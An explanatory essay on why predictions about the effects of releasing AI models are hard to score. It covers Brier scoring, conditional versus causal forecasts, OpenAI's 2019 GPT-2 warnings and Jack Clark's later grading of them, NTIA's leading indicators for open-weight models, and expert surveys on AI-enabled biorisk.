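# Why predictions about the consequences of releasing AI models are hard to score

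## What a release prediction is and how a forecast is scored

An artificial intelligence (AI) model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer obtains by training the model on data. Releasing a model means making it available to people outside its developer, either through a service the developer runs or as a file of weights that others can download. Developers and their critics make claims about the consequences of each release decision. Some claims concern harms, such as more phishing and disinformation, or help for someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Others concern benefits, such as cheaper research or better tools for languages that large companies neglect. A release forecast is a claim about what will happen if a developer releases a particular model, or does not.

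Scoring a forecast means comparing it with what happened, using a rule agreed on beforehand. Meteorologists have done this since the 1950s. Release forecasts are hard to score, partly because of how people word them and partly because of what anyone can observe afterwards.

### Forms of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options from fully closed systems, which nobody outside the developer can use, to fully open ones, whose weights, code and training data anyone can download. Many of the best-known models lie in between. With hosted access, the model stays on the developer's servers and people use it through an app or website. With access through an application programming interface (API), the model also stays on the developer's servers, but customers send requests from their own software and can sometimes fine-tune the model, which means training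 it a little further on examples they choose. In both cases the developer can watch for abuse, cut off accounts, and fix the model for everyone at once. A developer can also restrict access to selected customers or researchers, though it cannot always tell whether they share their credentials.

In a staged release, the developer publishes smaller or restricted versions first and the full model later, and uses the time between to look for misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its language model GPT-2, which it released in four sizes over nine months. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, planning to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

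An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. People often call such models open source, but most of their developers don't release the training code and data.

No developer can take back an open-weight release, because deleting the original does not affect copies on other people's machines. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and removed it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had by then downloaded the model and uploaded it again elsewhere. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they hold, which stops many casual users but not determined ones. Anyone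 who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards by retraining the model until it stops refusing harmful requests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company could neither add protections to those open-weight models nor revoke access after release.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities deliberately retraining a model for harm before its developer publishes it. OpenAI did this with the larger of its two models and concluded that even the retrained version fell short of its "High" threshold for biological, chemical and cyber capability. That finding concerns what the model can do, but a release forecast also has to cover what people will do with it.

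Irreversibility also makes predictions harder to score. A company that withdraws a hosted service can check whether the harm it suspected declines, but nobody can do this with open weights because they can't be recalled.

The form of release does not determine how many people will use a model. *Beyond Release* (2025) separates release from access, which includes the resources and usability people need to do anything with what a developer has published. The larger OpenAI model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which most households do not have, while the smaller one runs on systems with 16 GB. A forecaster who treats the two as equivalent because both are open-weight will probably misjudge how many people can use either.

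### What a score needs

Scoring a forecast requires a defined outcome, a deadline, a probability, a source that settles whether the outcome occurred, and a person with the authority to judge the result. That person applies a rule called the resolution criterion, which forecasters fix before anyone knows the outcome.

The probability has to be a number because people interpret the same words differently. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from 1961, when President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff to assess the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. The chiefs put the odds of success at roughly 30% but told him that the plan had "a fair chance". Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the assessment, later explained that he had expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy allegedly thought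 it meant something better. The paper also cites research in which people put numbers on such phrases. For the word "possible", the middle half of the answers spanned as much as 43 percentage points. A warning that a model "could enable" fraud is just as open to interpretation.

Vague outcomes are just as common. Metaculus, a website where people submit forecasts and build up a record of accuracy, advises question writers against "When will the United States collapse?" and prefers a question about the country's 2050 score in a named annual report on political freedom. OpenAI said in 2025 that it hoped its open-weight models would make health intelligence more widely accessible. The hope is reasonable, but nobody can mark it right or wrong because it has no date, quantity or source to consult.

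Even a specific claim can be hard to score at the deadline. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet about restaurants selling dishes of cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, the parties found it was unclear who had won because the terms didn't specify what counted as "regularly" selling something or as a restaurant, and an arbiter had to settle it. "Misuse" and "significant harm", which a release prediction might mention, are much harder to define.

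The choice of source can change what is being predicted. Someone who predicts that a public database will list 50 incidents involving a model is partly predicting how diligent the database's maintainers will be. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* includes checks for whether a question has turned into a forecast of what the named source will report when the writer wanted the true answer, and for whether there is a fallback.

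### The Brier score

The most common score for a yes-or-no forecast goes back to a 1950 article by Glenn W. Brier in the *Monthly Weather Review*. Let p be the stated probability and let x be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is (p − x)², so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that, within a year of a model's release, a national police agency will announce a prosecution in which the defendant used the model. If the agency does, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it doesn't, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who answers 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so an average above 0.25 is worse than expressing no opinion.

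Two versions of the Brier score are in use, and it is easy to compare scores from different versions by mistake. Brier's original definition adds the squared gaps between forecast and result for both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes, while many people now use half that sum. Mellers and colleagues define the score as the full sum, but for a 60% forecast that came true they print 0.16, which is the single squared gap, instead of 0.32.

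The squaring has a purpose. Take a forecaster who privately believes that an event has a 70% chance, and who wonders whether to say something bolder or something safer:

| Stated probability | Score if it happens | Score if it does not | Average the forecaster should expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

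Forecasters get the lowest expected score by stating the probability they believe. For any belief q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p = q, and the second reflects the uncertainty of the event itself, which the forecaster can't control. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe, and strictly proper if they expect a worse score for any other answer. If the Brier score used the absolute difference between p and x instead of the squared difference, a forecaster who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying so and 0.30 for claiming certainty, and so would do better by exaggerating.

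In public arguments about release, people tend to use a cruder rule and ask who turned out to be right. Statisticians call this the zero–one score, which counts a forecast as correct if it fell on the right side of 50%. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that the rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives the same score to all forecasts on the same side of the threshold. For example, critics who said 51% and 99% would get the same score.

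A single forecast shows very little, even with a good scoring rule. If 70% is exactly the right probability for an event, the event still fails to happen three times in ten. A series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events they gave a 70% chance happen. The series has to be long. If a forecaster keeps saying 70% when the true rate is 60%, at least seven out of ten events will still happen about 38% of the time, and the forecaster will look well calibrated. With a hundred events, at least seventy will happen only about one time in forty.

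Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. Suppose a critic puts the chance of a serious incident after each release at 5% and the developer puts it at 1%. After a quiet release, the critic scores 0.0025 and the developer 0.0001. After an incident, the scores are 0.9025 and 0.9801. One incident therefore outweighs about 32 quiet releases, and until one happens the developer will have the better (lower) score, even if the critic's estimate is correct.

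Calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. *Calibeating* (2022) describes two people forecasting rain in a place where it rains every other day. One gives a 100% chance on wet days and 0% on dry days, while the other gives 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated in the long run, but their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, because the Brier score also reflects how well a forecaster separates days when the event happens from days when it does not.

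Forecasting tournaments have shown that people can have this skill and keep it. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran four yearly tournaments on geopolitical questions. Mellers and colleagues, whose team collected over a million forecasts on some 500 events, called the top 2% of forecasters at the end of each year superforecasters. These people stayed accurate year after year, whereas they would have slipped back towards the average if their results had been luck. But they were tested on hundreds of questions with clear answers, and nobody has yet assembled a comparable set for releases of AI models.

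### Plain, conditional and causal forecasts

The police example is a plain forecast of an event, with no "if" attached, but much of the argument about release takes another form. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses statistical notation to distinguish three quantities, each of which has a counterpart in release decisions.

A plain forecast gives P(Y), the probability of an outcome Y, such as "By the end of 2027 a national police agency will announce a fraud prosecution in which the defendant used an open-weight model."

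A conditional forecast gives P(Y | X), the probability of Y in cases where X occurs. An example is the probability that, if this developer publishes the weights of its new model by June, such a prosecution involving that model will follow within a year.

A causal forecast gives P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if someone brings X about rather than just observes that it happened. The forecast "Publishing the weights instead of keeping the model on a hosted service will make such a prosecution more likely" compares two such probabilities.

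A conditional forecast does not show whether the condition would cause the outcome. *Prediction market does not imply causation* (Dynomight, 2022) gives an example from the war in Ukraine. A market that ran on internet points gave an 18% chance of a nuclear launch in 2022 if NATO declared a no-fly zone, and its prices implied a 5.4% chance if NATO did not. Traders may have thought that a no-fly zone would lead to escalation, but the same prices would make sense if the declaration itself had no effect and only revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to do other dangerous things.

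With releases, the distortion could easily run the opposite way, since developers presumably prefer to publish the weights of the models that worry them least. Suppose that half of a company's models look safe in testing and half look worrying. The company publishes the weights of 80% of the safe-looking models and 20% of the worrying ones, and hosts the rest. Suppose serious misuse follows 5% of the safe-looking models and 30% of the worrying ones, regardless of how the company distributes them. Misuse will follow 10% of the open-weight releases and 25% of the hosted ones. A forecaster who states those two conditional probabilities will score well, but a reader who takes them as advice will conclude that publishing weights cuts misuse by more than half, when in this example it has no effect on misuse.

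Predicting an outcome accurately doesn't show what an intervention would do. *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (Hernán, Hsu and Healy, 2018) gives the example that a previous hospital stay helps predict which heart patients will die, but this doesn't mean that keeping patients out of hospital would save lives. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces a causal question about what the release would change. Marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to that of existing models and other technology, also concerns this causal effect.

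These kinds of release forecasts are hard to score for four reasons. A conditional forecast lapses if the developer never meets its condition, just as traders in a conditional market get their stakes back in that case. A claim may be so vague that its author and its critics could both say they were right. Harm may go unreported or become public only after the deadline. Scoring a causal forecast requires knowing what would have happened if the developer had decided otherwise, which nobody can observe.

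## The GPT-2 warnings of 2019 and the grades they could be given

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 illustrates these difficulties. The company published its warnings nine months before it released the full model, and it reported its findings on the day of the release. Five years later, one of the people who had signed the warnings graded them. The grade depends heavily on a rule that nobody wrote down in 2019.

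GPT-2 predicts the next word of a text, and it can write whole pages by doing this repeatedly. OpenAI trained it on 40 GB of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It could continue a news story from an opening line, although OpenAI estimated that only about half of its attempts were reasonable even on familiar topics.

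### What OpenAI wrote

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It withheld the full model, citing concerns about malicious use, and released a much smaller one. OpenAI wrote that it could "anticipate" AI writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It could "also imagine" people using such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, automate abusive or fake social media posts, and automate spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money).

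OpenAI gave no date, probability or quantity for any of these items. It wrote of "these models", so it is unclear whether the warning concerned GPT-2 itself or the more capable models that would follow it. It added that there might be other malicious applications it could not yet anticipate, so almost any later misuse would fit the list.

OpenAI said it held GPT-2 back because it feared that people would use large language models to produce deceptive, biased or abusive language "at scale", but it gave no figure for scale. It called the decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model.

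### The staged release and its findings

In May, OpenAI moved from withholding the full model to releasing it in stages, MIT Technology Review reported. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, the stages left time to analyse risks and benefits between releases. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate, out of 10, the credibility of text from the three largest of the four models.

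| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI said it was more inclined to publish the fourth and largest model because readers in the survey found its text only slightly more believable than the third model's. The survey did not measure whether anyone was using such text to deceive people.

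Another partner, a centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies that studies extremism, fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and got synthetic propaganda for each ideology. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, but not whether any had.

OpenAI reported that it had so far seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. Its staff had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but had found no code, documentation or instances of misuse. They added that they could not be aware of every threat.

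This finding calls for caution, partly because machine-written text is hard to recognise. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output, which the company considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a detector caught 95% of machine-written messages, wrongly flagged 5% of human ones, and scanned 100,000 messages of which 100 were machine-written, it would flag 95 of those and 4,995 human messages. Fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct. Someone looking for GPT-2 spam in 2019 could easily have missed a small campaign.

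### What critics said in 2019

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that many machine-learning researchers criticised the decision to withhold the model, which looked to them like an attempt to create hype, while people in AI policy were largely positive. According to VentureBeat, François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called it a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF objected to "existential fear-mongering about vague threats".

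Critics fairly complained that the GPT-2 warnings were vague, but their own predictions were often vague too. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* (2019) quotes Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, as saying, "We're still very far away from the risks." She gave no number of years, so a supporter could count misuse in 2023 as proof that she was right, and an opponent could count it as proof that she was wrong. Sam Bowman of New York University predicted that OpenAI's compromise would slow researchers down with no real long-term effect on safety. Testing that would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

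Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* that none of OpenAI's published samples was good enough for a malicious person to use directly. He expected people to become more sceptical of text, as they had of photographs after Photoshop. The evidence on his first claim is mixed. In a Cornell study that OpenAI cited in August, 72% of one group judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. But a person had picked out some of the better samples, as a disinformation team presumably would, and readers may find an article credible without acting on it. Zhang also added a correction because he had linked to the wrong set of raw outputs. The right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's hand-picked stories.

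The easiest predictions to check were about copying the model. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, put the cost of reproducing it at about $100,000 and, in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), expected another organisation to need at least a couple of months. Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who defended OpenAI's decision in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, thought a version would probably be online within a few months. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a model of the full size. Howard's time estimate is consistent with that record. Zelikman's was wrong if "a few months" meant six or fewer. These predictions can be checked this far because models are published openly, whereas spammers have every reason to hide what they do.

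### Clark's verdict five years later

Jack Clark, who signed the February post and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, returned to it in June 2024 in issue 375 of his newsletter, *Import AI*. He wrote that everything on the lists had happened, but mostly with significantly better AI systems that came out far later. He and his colleagues had thought the effects were imminent and significant, but in his view they turned out to be further away and, so far, less significant.

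Clark also thought the list had missed what was probably the most disruptive use, the mass production of low-grade content to make money. He blamed part of the error on the team imagining attackers with OpenAI's own skill and resources. Few such attackers exist, and misuse spread only once people had simple tools such as ChatGPT. He concluded that people in his position can often predict what will happen, but have a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely.

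Clark was grading his own work, though not generously. He cited no cases to support his claim that everything on the list had happened, so his verdict is an informed participant's judgment. He also revealed that the team had believed the harms were close, which OpenAI had not stated in the 2019 post. The warning would have been much easier to grade if OpenAI had written down that belief with a date.

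### One warning under four rules

OpenAI attached no probability to its warning about automated spam and phishing. For illustration, this example uses invented probabilities of 70% for OpenAI and 20% for an imaginary sceptic. The table gives the Brier score of each under four rules that someone could reasonably choose today.

| Rule for marking the warning | Did it happen? | Score for 70% | Score for 20% |
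|---|---|---|---|
| Someone does it with GPT-2 within nine months of the announcement | No known case | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Someone does it with any language model by 2024 | Yes, on Clark's account | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| It reaches a stated scale | Depends on the figure | 0.49 or 0.09 | 0.04 or 0.64 |
| It reaches a stated severity | Depends on the threshold | 0.49 or 0.09 | 0.04 or 0.64 |

The 70% forecast's score goes from 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 anyone can get by always saying 50%, to 0.09, which is very good. The sceptic's score gets worse, so the choice of rule determines which forecaster scores better.

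The choice of rule affects the score more the further a forecast is from 50%. The two possible Brier scores for a forecast of p differ by |1 − 2p|, which is 0 at 50%, 0.40 at 70% and 0.90 at 95%. Howard wrote of the technology that he was "sure it will be used maliciously". If "sure" means 100%, he scores a perfect 0 under the second rule and the worst possible 1 under the first.

Each rule has its own problems. The first, which looks the strictest, uses a nine-month period that ended just as OpenAI published the full model. Until then, outsiders had only the smaller versions, and they had the 774-million-parameter one for less than three months. If the warning was about the effects of publishing the full model, its condition had not yet been met, so the forecast should be left unscored instead of getting 0.49. It would be fairer to start counting in November 2019.

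The second rule has the opposite fault. It allows five years and counts any model from any developer, so it is very easy to pass, and passing it gives little evidence about whether OpenAI should have held back GPT-2 in particular. OpenAI could get a good score because a criminal wrote an email with a much better model in 2023.

The third rule requires a figure for "at scale". A forecaster who set it at one campaign of a thousand emails would probably count the warning as correct. If the figure were half of all phishing email, someone would have to estimate how much of it language models wrote, and the detector arithmetic above shows how wrong that estimate can be.

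The fourth rule concerns how much damage would be enough to confirm the warning. Clark's remark that the internet "still has integrity" suggests that the warning would fail if the threshold were a general collapse of trust in online messages. A threshold of one victim losing money would be far easier to meet, though someone would still need to document a case in which a model wrote the message.

Anyone choosing among these rules now already knows what grade each would give. Turning a warning into a question with a fixed grading rule before the release avoids this problem, and it was possible in February 2019.

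### Having readers infer the probability

The 70% was invented, but researchers have a more disciplined way to put numbers on vague text. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues tried it on 14 documents about international politics in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). Nine came from Stratfor, which sells political analysis. Three came from Jane's, a publisher known for its work on military capabilities, and two came from the US intelligence community.

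The researchers extracted all 237 events that the documents forecast, keeping close to the original wording. They then asked several readers to write down the probability that the text conveyed for each event, regardless of their own beliefs, and averaged the answers. Separate raters, who did not see the documents or the probabilities, researched whether each event had occurred. The researchers then compared the averaged probabilities with the raters' findings, as they would for any numerical forecast.

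Readers agreed reasonably well. For the 201 events to which all three main readers assigned a probability, the correlation between them was 0.70, where the maximum is 1. But one reader's probabilities averaged 71% and another's 62%, and they disagreed widely on a few statements. For example, they inferred probabilities of 70%, 30% and 50% that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The raters agreed 79% of the time when both gave a verdict, and 50 of the 237 events received no verdict.

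For the remaining 187, the inferred probabilities were on average 11 percentage points away from the share of events that came true, similar to what earlier studies found when analysts gave numbers directly. The average gap between probability and outcome looked much worse, at 0.36, compared with 0.50 for always saying 50%. Lehner and colleagues attribute this to how analysts choose what to write about. Analysts leave out obvious forecasts and prefer events they think likely, so even a perfectly calibrated author whose published forecasts were all near 75% would have an average gap of about 0.37. Lehner and colleagues therefore consider calibration the informative measure for such documents.

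The researchers also checked for hindsight bias, since most of their readers were assigning probabilities to old forecasts and might have given higher ones to events they knew had happened. For three documents, the readers assigned probabilities before the events were due. These probabilities were about as well calibrated as the others and better at separating events that happened from those that didn't, so hindsight did not seem to have improved the scores of the older forecasts. The researchers did not claim that this would hold generally, and recommended including readers who know nothing about the subject.

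Someone could ask a panel what probability OpenAI's 2019 post conveys for automated phishing. "We can also imagine" expresses a possibility, and some readers would infer 10%, some 80%, and others would decline to answer, as the method allows. When a document had no clear time period, the researchers supplied one. For GPT-2 that would mean choosing between nine months and five years, and the score would depend on that choice. The method also leaves out forecasts that depend on another event, and on one reading OpenAI's warning depended on whether it published the full model. Four warnings from one post are also far too few to measure calibration. The method could fill in a missing probability, but it would be more useful on a large collection of release warnings by many developers and critics.

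### Whether a precaution is a forecast

A good defence of OpenAI against this grading is that the company was taking a precaution. People who insure a house are not predicting a fire, so they are not wrong if none happens. OpenAI wrote that it was unsure of its decision, which it presented as a way to give the field more time. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) likewise describes the staged release as an attempt to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. On this view, the absence of misuse by November 2019 does not count against the decision.

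The reply is that a precaution makes sense only if the danger is likely enough to justify the losses it causes. Let p be the probability that publishing a model leads to serious misuse, H the resulting harm, r the share of that harm which waiting prevents, and C the loss to researchers and legitimate users from waiting. Waiting is worthwhile when p × r × H is greater than C, which means p must be greater than C/(r × H). As an invented example, suppose H is 50 times C and r is one fifth. Then p has to be above 10%, so someone who accepts those numbers and chooses to wait is implicitly claiming that serious misuse is more than 10% likely.

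Deciding to wait implies only a minimum probability of misuse. A developer who believes the risk is 15% and one who believes it is 90% would both wait, but they would get very different Brier scores. The defence is therefore right that nobody can score the decision as a forecast, and that one release without misuse does not refute it, since misuse with a 15% probability usually does not happen. But critics are entitled to ask for the numbers behind the decision. In the same example, if other groups can copy the model so quickly that waiting prevents only a fiftieth of the harm, the threshold rises to 100% and waiting is not worthwhile even if misuse is certain. The case for waiting therefore depends partly on predictions about copying. Clark later argued that nobody could control a technology whose cost had fallen more than a hundredfold in five years. He also suspected that the slow release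 had provoked some of the copying.

OpenAI's statements show that it had estimates of some kind for how likely misuse was, but it published only whether the risk was higher or lower. In May 2019 it judged that the risk of misuse was higher for the second model than for the first, and substantially lower than for the full model. In November it added that people would be more likely to misuse text generators if the output became more reliable and coherent.

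The reply does not address one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-2, which was to start a debate about when researchers should hold work back. Zelikman valued the decision largely for this, and thought it better to have the argument over a model with limited consequences than to wait for a dangerous one. This reason could hold even if the chance of misuse was close to zero. Testing it would mean checking whether developers changed how they publish, and a count of phishing emails would not help.

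## Expert surveys and warnings that depend on future capability

OpenAI's 2019 post left readers unsure whether its warnings were about GPT-2 or its successors. Many later warnings are plainly about models that do not exist yet. They take the form "if models reach capability X, releasing them will cause harm Y." To score such a warning, someone first has to establish that a developer has built and released a model with capability X.

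A warning about a future capability can't be proved wrong until a model has that capability. Suppose a critic says that publishing the weights of a model able to guide a novice through making a virus will lead to an epidemic. Until such a model exists, years without an epidemic are consistent with the warning, and so is the safe release of a weaker model.

A warning may also go untested because developers believe it and hold back the model that reaches X. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, only to organisations it had approved, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). This release will not show what the general public would have done with the model.

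If the critic never defines X, for example by warning only about "sufficiently capable models", no release can prove the warning false. After a harmless release the critic can reply that the model was not capable enough, and after a harmful one that it was. Harm is then the only evidence that a model reached X, so the warning is true by definition.

Naming a test and a passing score avoids this, provided that both stay fixed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the development of novel biological and chemical weapons among recent changes to the company's safety policy. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a forecaster who writes "once a model crosses Anthropic's threshold" has to name the version, or the forecast will change meaning when the policy does.

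### Leading indicators

The US government faced this difficulty when deciding whether to restrict open-weight models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 asked the Department of Commerce for advice, and one of its agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gathered 332 public comments. NTIA concluded in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It said models were changing too fast for anyone to extrapolate from current ones.

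NTIA therefore recommended that the government watch for signs that the condition was close to being met. It called these signs leading indicators, meaning measures of the future risks, benefits and capabilities of open-weight models. Officials need them early because nobody can remove a capability from circulation once an open-weight model has it.

One leading indicator is what the best closed models can do, since open-weight models tend to catch up. Another is how fast open-weight models are improving compared with closed ones. NTIA called the delay before they catch up the "policymaking runway", and commenters disagreed about its length. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* cites one estimate of about a year and a half and another of six months to a year. Stability AI told the agency that open models had once needed about 28 months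 to approach GPT-2, but only about eight to rival the later GPT-3.5. The first figure is odd, because OpenAI published GPT-2's full weights nine months after announcing it. Meta replied that nobody could give a general estimate.

For each risk, NTIA wanted officials to keep one or more indicators, a threshold for each indicator, and a list of possible responses. In its example, a malicious person uses a model to make a weapon. One indicator is how much training that person would still need, from a doctorate down to an average adult's education. Another is where they could get the materials, from a heavily regulated supplier to a local shop. If someone with a master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting the models or the materials. If it still took a doctorate and a regulated supplier,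 the government could choose not to act.

This improves on "sufficiently capable" because a team of experts can test a model and report which row of the table it falls in. They would still have to judge what an average adult could do with the model's help, which is difficult without watching average adults try. NTIA offered its thresholds only as an illustration and left the real ones to specialists. It attached no probability to what would follow if a model crossed a threshold, so its method helps people define X and notice when models reach it, but not score a claim about Y.

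### The 2025 biorisk survey

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters for the missing probabilities. It had invited the forecasters because they did well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. Its paper, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, calls this the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons.

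The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. Most of the 46 held doctorates, and 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

The institute asked all participants for the probability that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. It then described 13 capabilities that language models might acquire and asked how each would change the answer. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of problems in troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Another was enabling a given share of non-experts, either 10% or 50%, to synthesise live influenza virus. The institute published these medians for the experts:

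| What the experts assumed | Yearly risk of the epidemic |
|---|---|
| Nothing in particular | 0.3% |
| Models match the top virology team | 1.5% |
| Models enable half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by about as much as the virology test did, and the generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

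The last row combines several measures. Companies would have to keep the weights of their most advanced models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Major economies would also have to require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove most of the added risk. But the institute asked about closed weights and jailbreak protection together, so a developer deciding whether to publish weights can't tell from the 0.4% how much closed weights alone would contribute.

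The 1.5% estimate applies if models have a certain skill, regardless of who has access to them, so it isn't a release forecast either.

### The condition that models met early

In April 2025, a few months after the survey, the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model on the virology questions and found that it matched the top team. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030, and most experts had expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute thought models had probably also met a second condition, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

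Anyone can score this part of the survey. A respondent whose median date falls after 2030 gives models less than a 50% chance of meeting the condition by the end of 2030. Models did meet it, so that forecast's Brier score is worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%. The same respondents would presumably have done far worse on a question with a deadline of April 2025, where a 5% forecast would score 0.90.

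The score reflects a mistake about a test, and respondents may have made it by overrating the virologists as well as underrating the models. The published abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes the April work as a baselining study, meaning that researchers measured how well people do in order to compare the model with them.

Forecasting errors are also detected sooner when a capability arrives early than when it arrives late. If experts expect 13 capabilities to arrive in the 2030s, the only errors detectable in 2025 are capabilities that have already arrived. An arrival in 2045 would also be an error, but it is twenty years away. One or two early arrivals out of 13 would therefore be weak evidence, on their own, that experts generally expect capabilities later than they arrive.

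Parry, Williams and colleagues remark in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute's post about a later survey, that models' benchmark performance has been outpacing most forecasters' near-term expectations. Participants in that survey, however, overestimated how much models would help novices in a laboratory trial. Forecasters who underestimate test scores and overestimate practical help could easily misjudge how strongly one leads to the other, and the 1.5% depends on that link.

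The two surveys can also be compared. A forecaster's overall probability of an epidemic must be at least the probability that models meet the condition multiplied by the risk if they do. If one person had given both of the experts' medians, 0.3% as the baseline and 1.5% if models met the condition, that person must have put the chance of the condition at no more than 0.3/1.5, or 20%. This is consistent with expecting models to meet it after 2030. Once models met it, that person should have raised their estimate to 1.5%.

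The later survey started after the April test, with a different panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Their median forecast for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 was again 0.3%, although the definition now also covered outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning the result of the laboratory trial.

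Perhaps the second panel thought the virology test mattered less than the first panel did, or assumed that safeguards were already keeping the risk down. Some may not have known that models had passed. The comparison doesn't show which panel was closer to the truth, but the second panel's direct estimate of the risk was not the one a reader would have expected from the first survey's conditional forecast.

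### Why nobody can score the 1.5%

Even with the condition met, reaching the end of 2028 without an epidemic would do little to settle a disagreement about the risk. Suppose one person puts the yearly risk in a world with such models at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. The probability of a year without an epidemic is 0.997 on the first estimate and 0.985 on the second. Someone who began 2028 with no preference between the two would therefore end such a year with odds of 0.997 to 0.985, or about 1.012 to 1, in favour of the lower estimate.

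Each further quiet year multiplies the odds by the same factor. To reach odds of 20 to 1, a common standard for fairly strong evidence, the number of years n has to satisfy

n = ln 20 / ln(0.997/0.985) ≈ 247.

The wait would probably be longer than 247 years, because even if the lower estimate is exactly right, the chance of going that long without an epidemic is only about 48%. A single epidemic would be five times as likely under the higher estimate (1.5% a year) as under the lower one (0.3%), so it would offset the evidence from about 133 years without one. The calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant for centuries, although the models that are supposed to cause it change every few months.

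An epidemic would be far more informative than a quiet year, but someone would have to decide whether humans caused it. The origin of Covid-19 is still disputed, so a 2018 forecast of a human-caused epidemic in 2020 would have no agreed result. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a US policy group, warned in 2026 that "we are still not fully ready to determine responsibility" for the next biological attack, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. The institute's definition in the later survey also includes accidental laboratory leaks, which may have nothing to do with AI.

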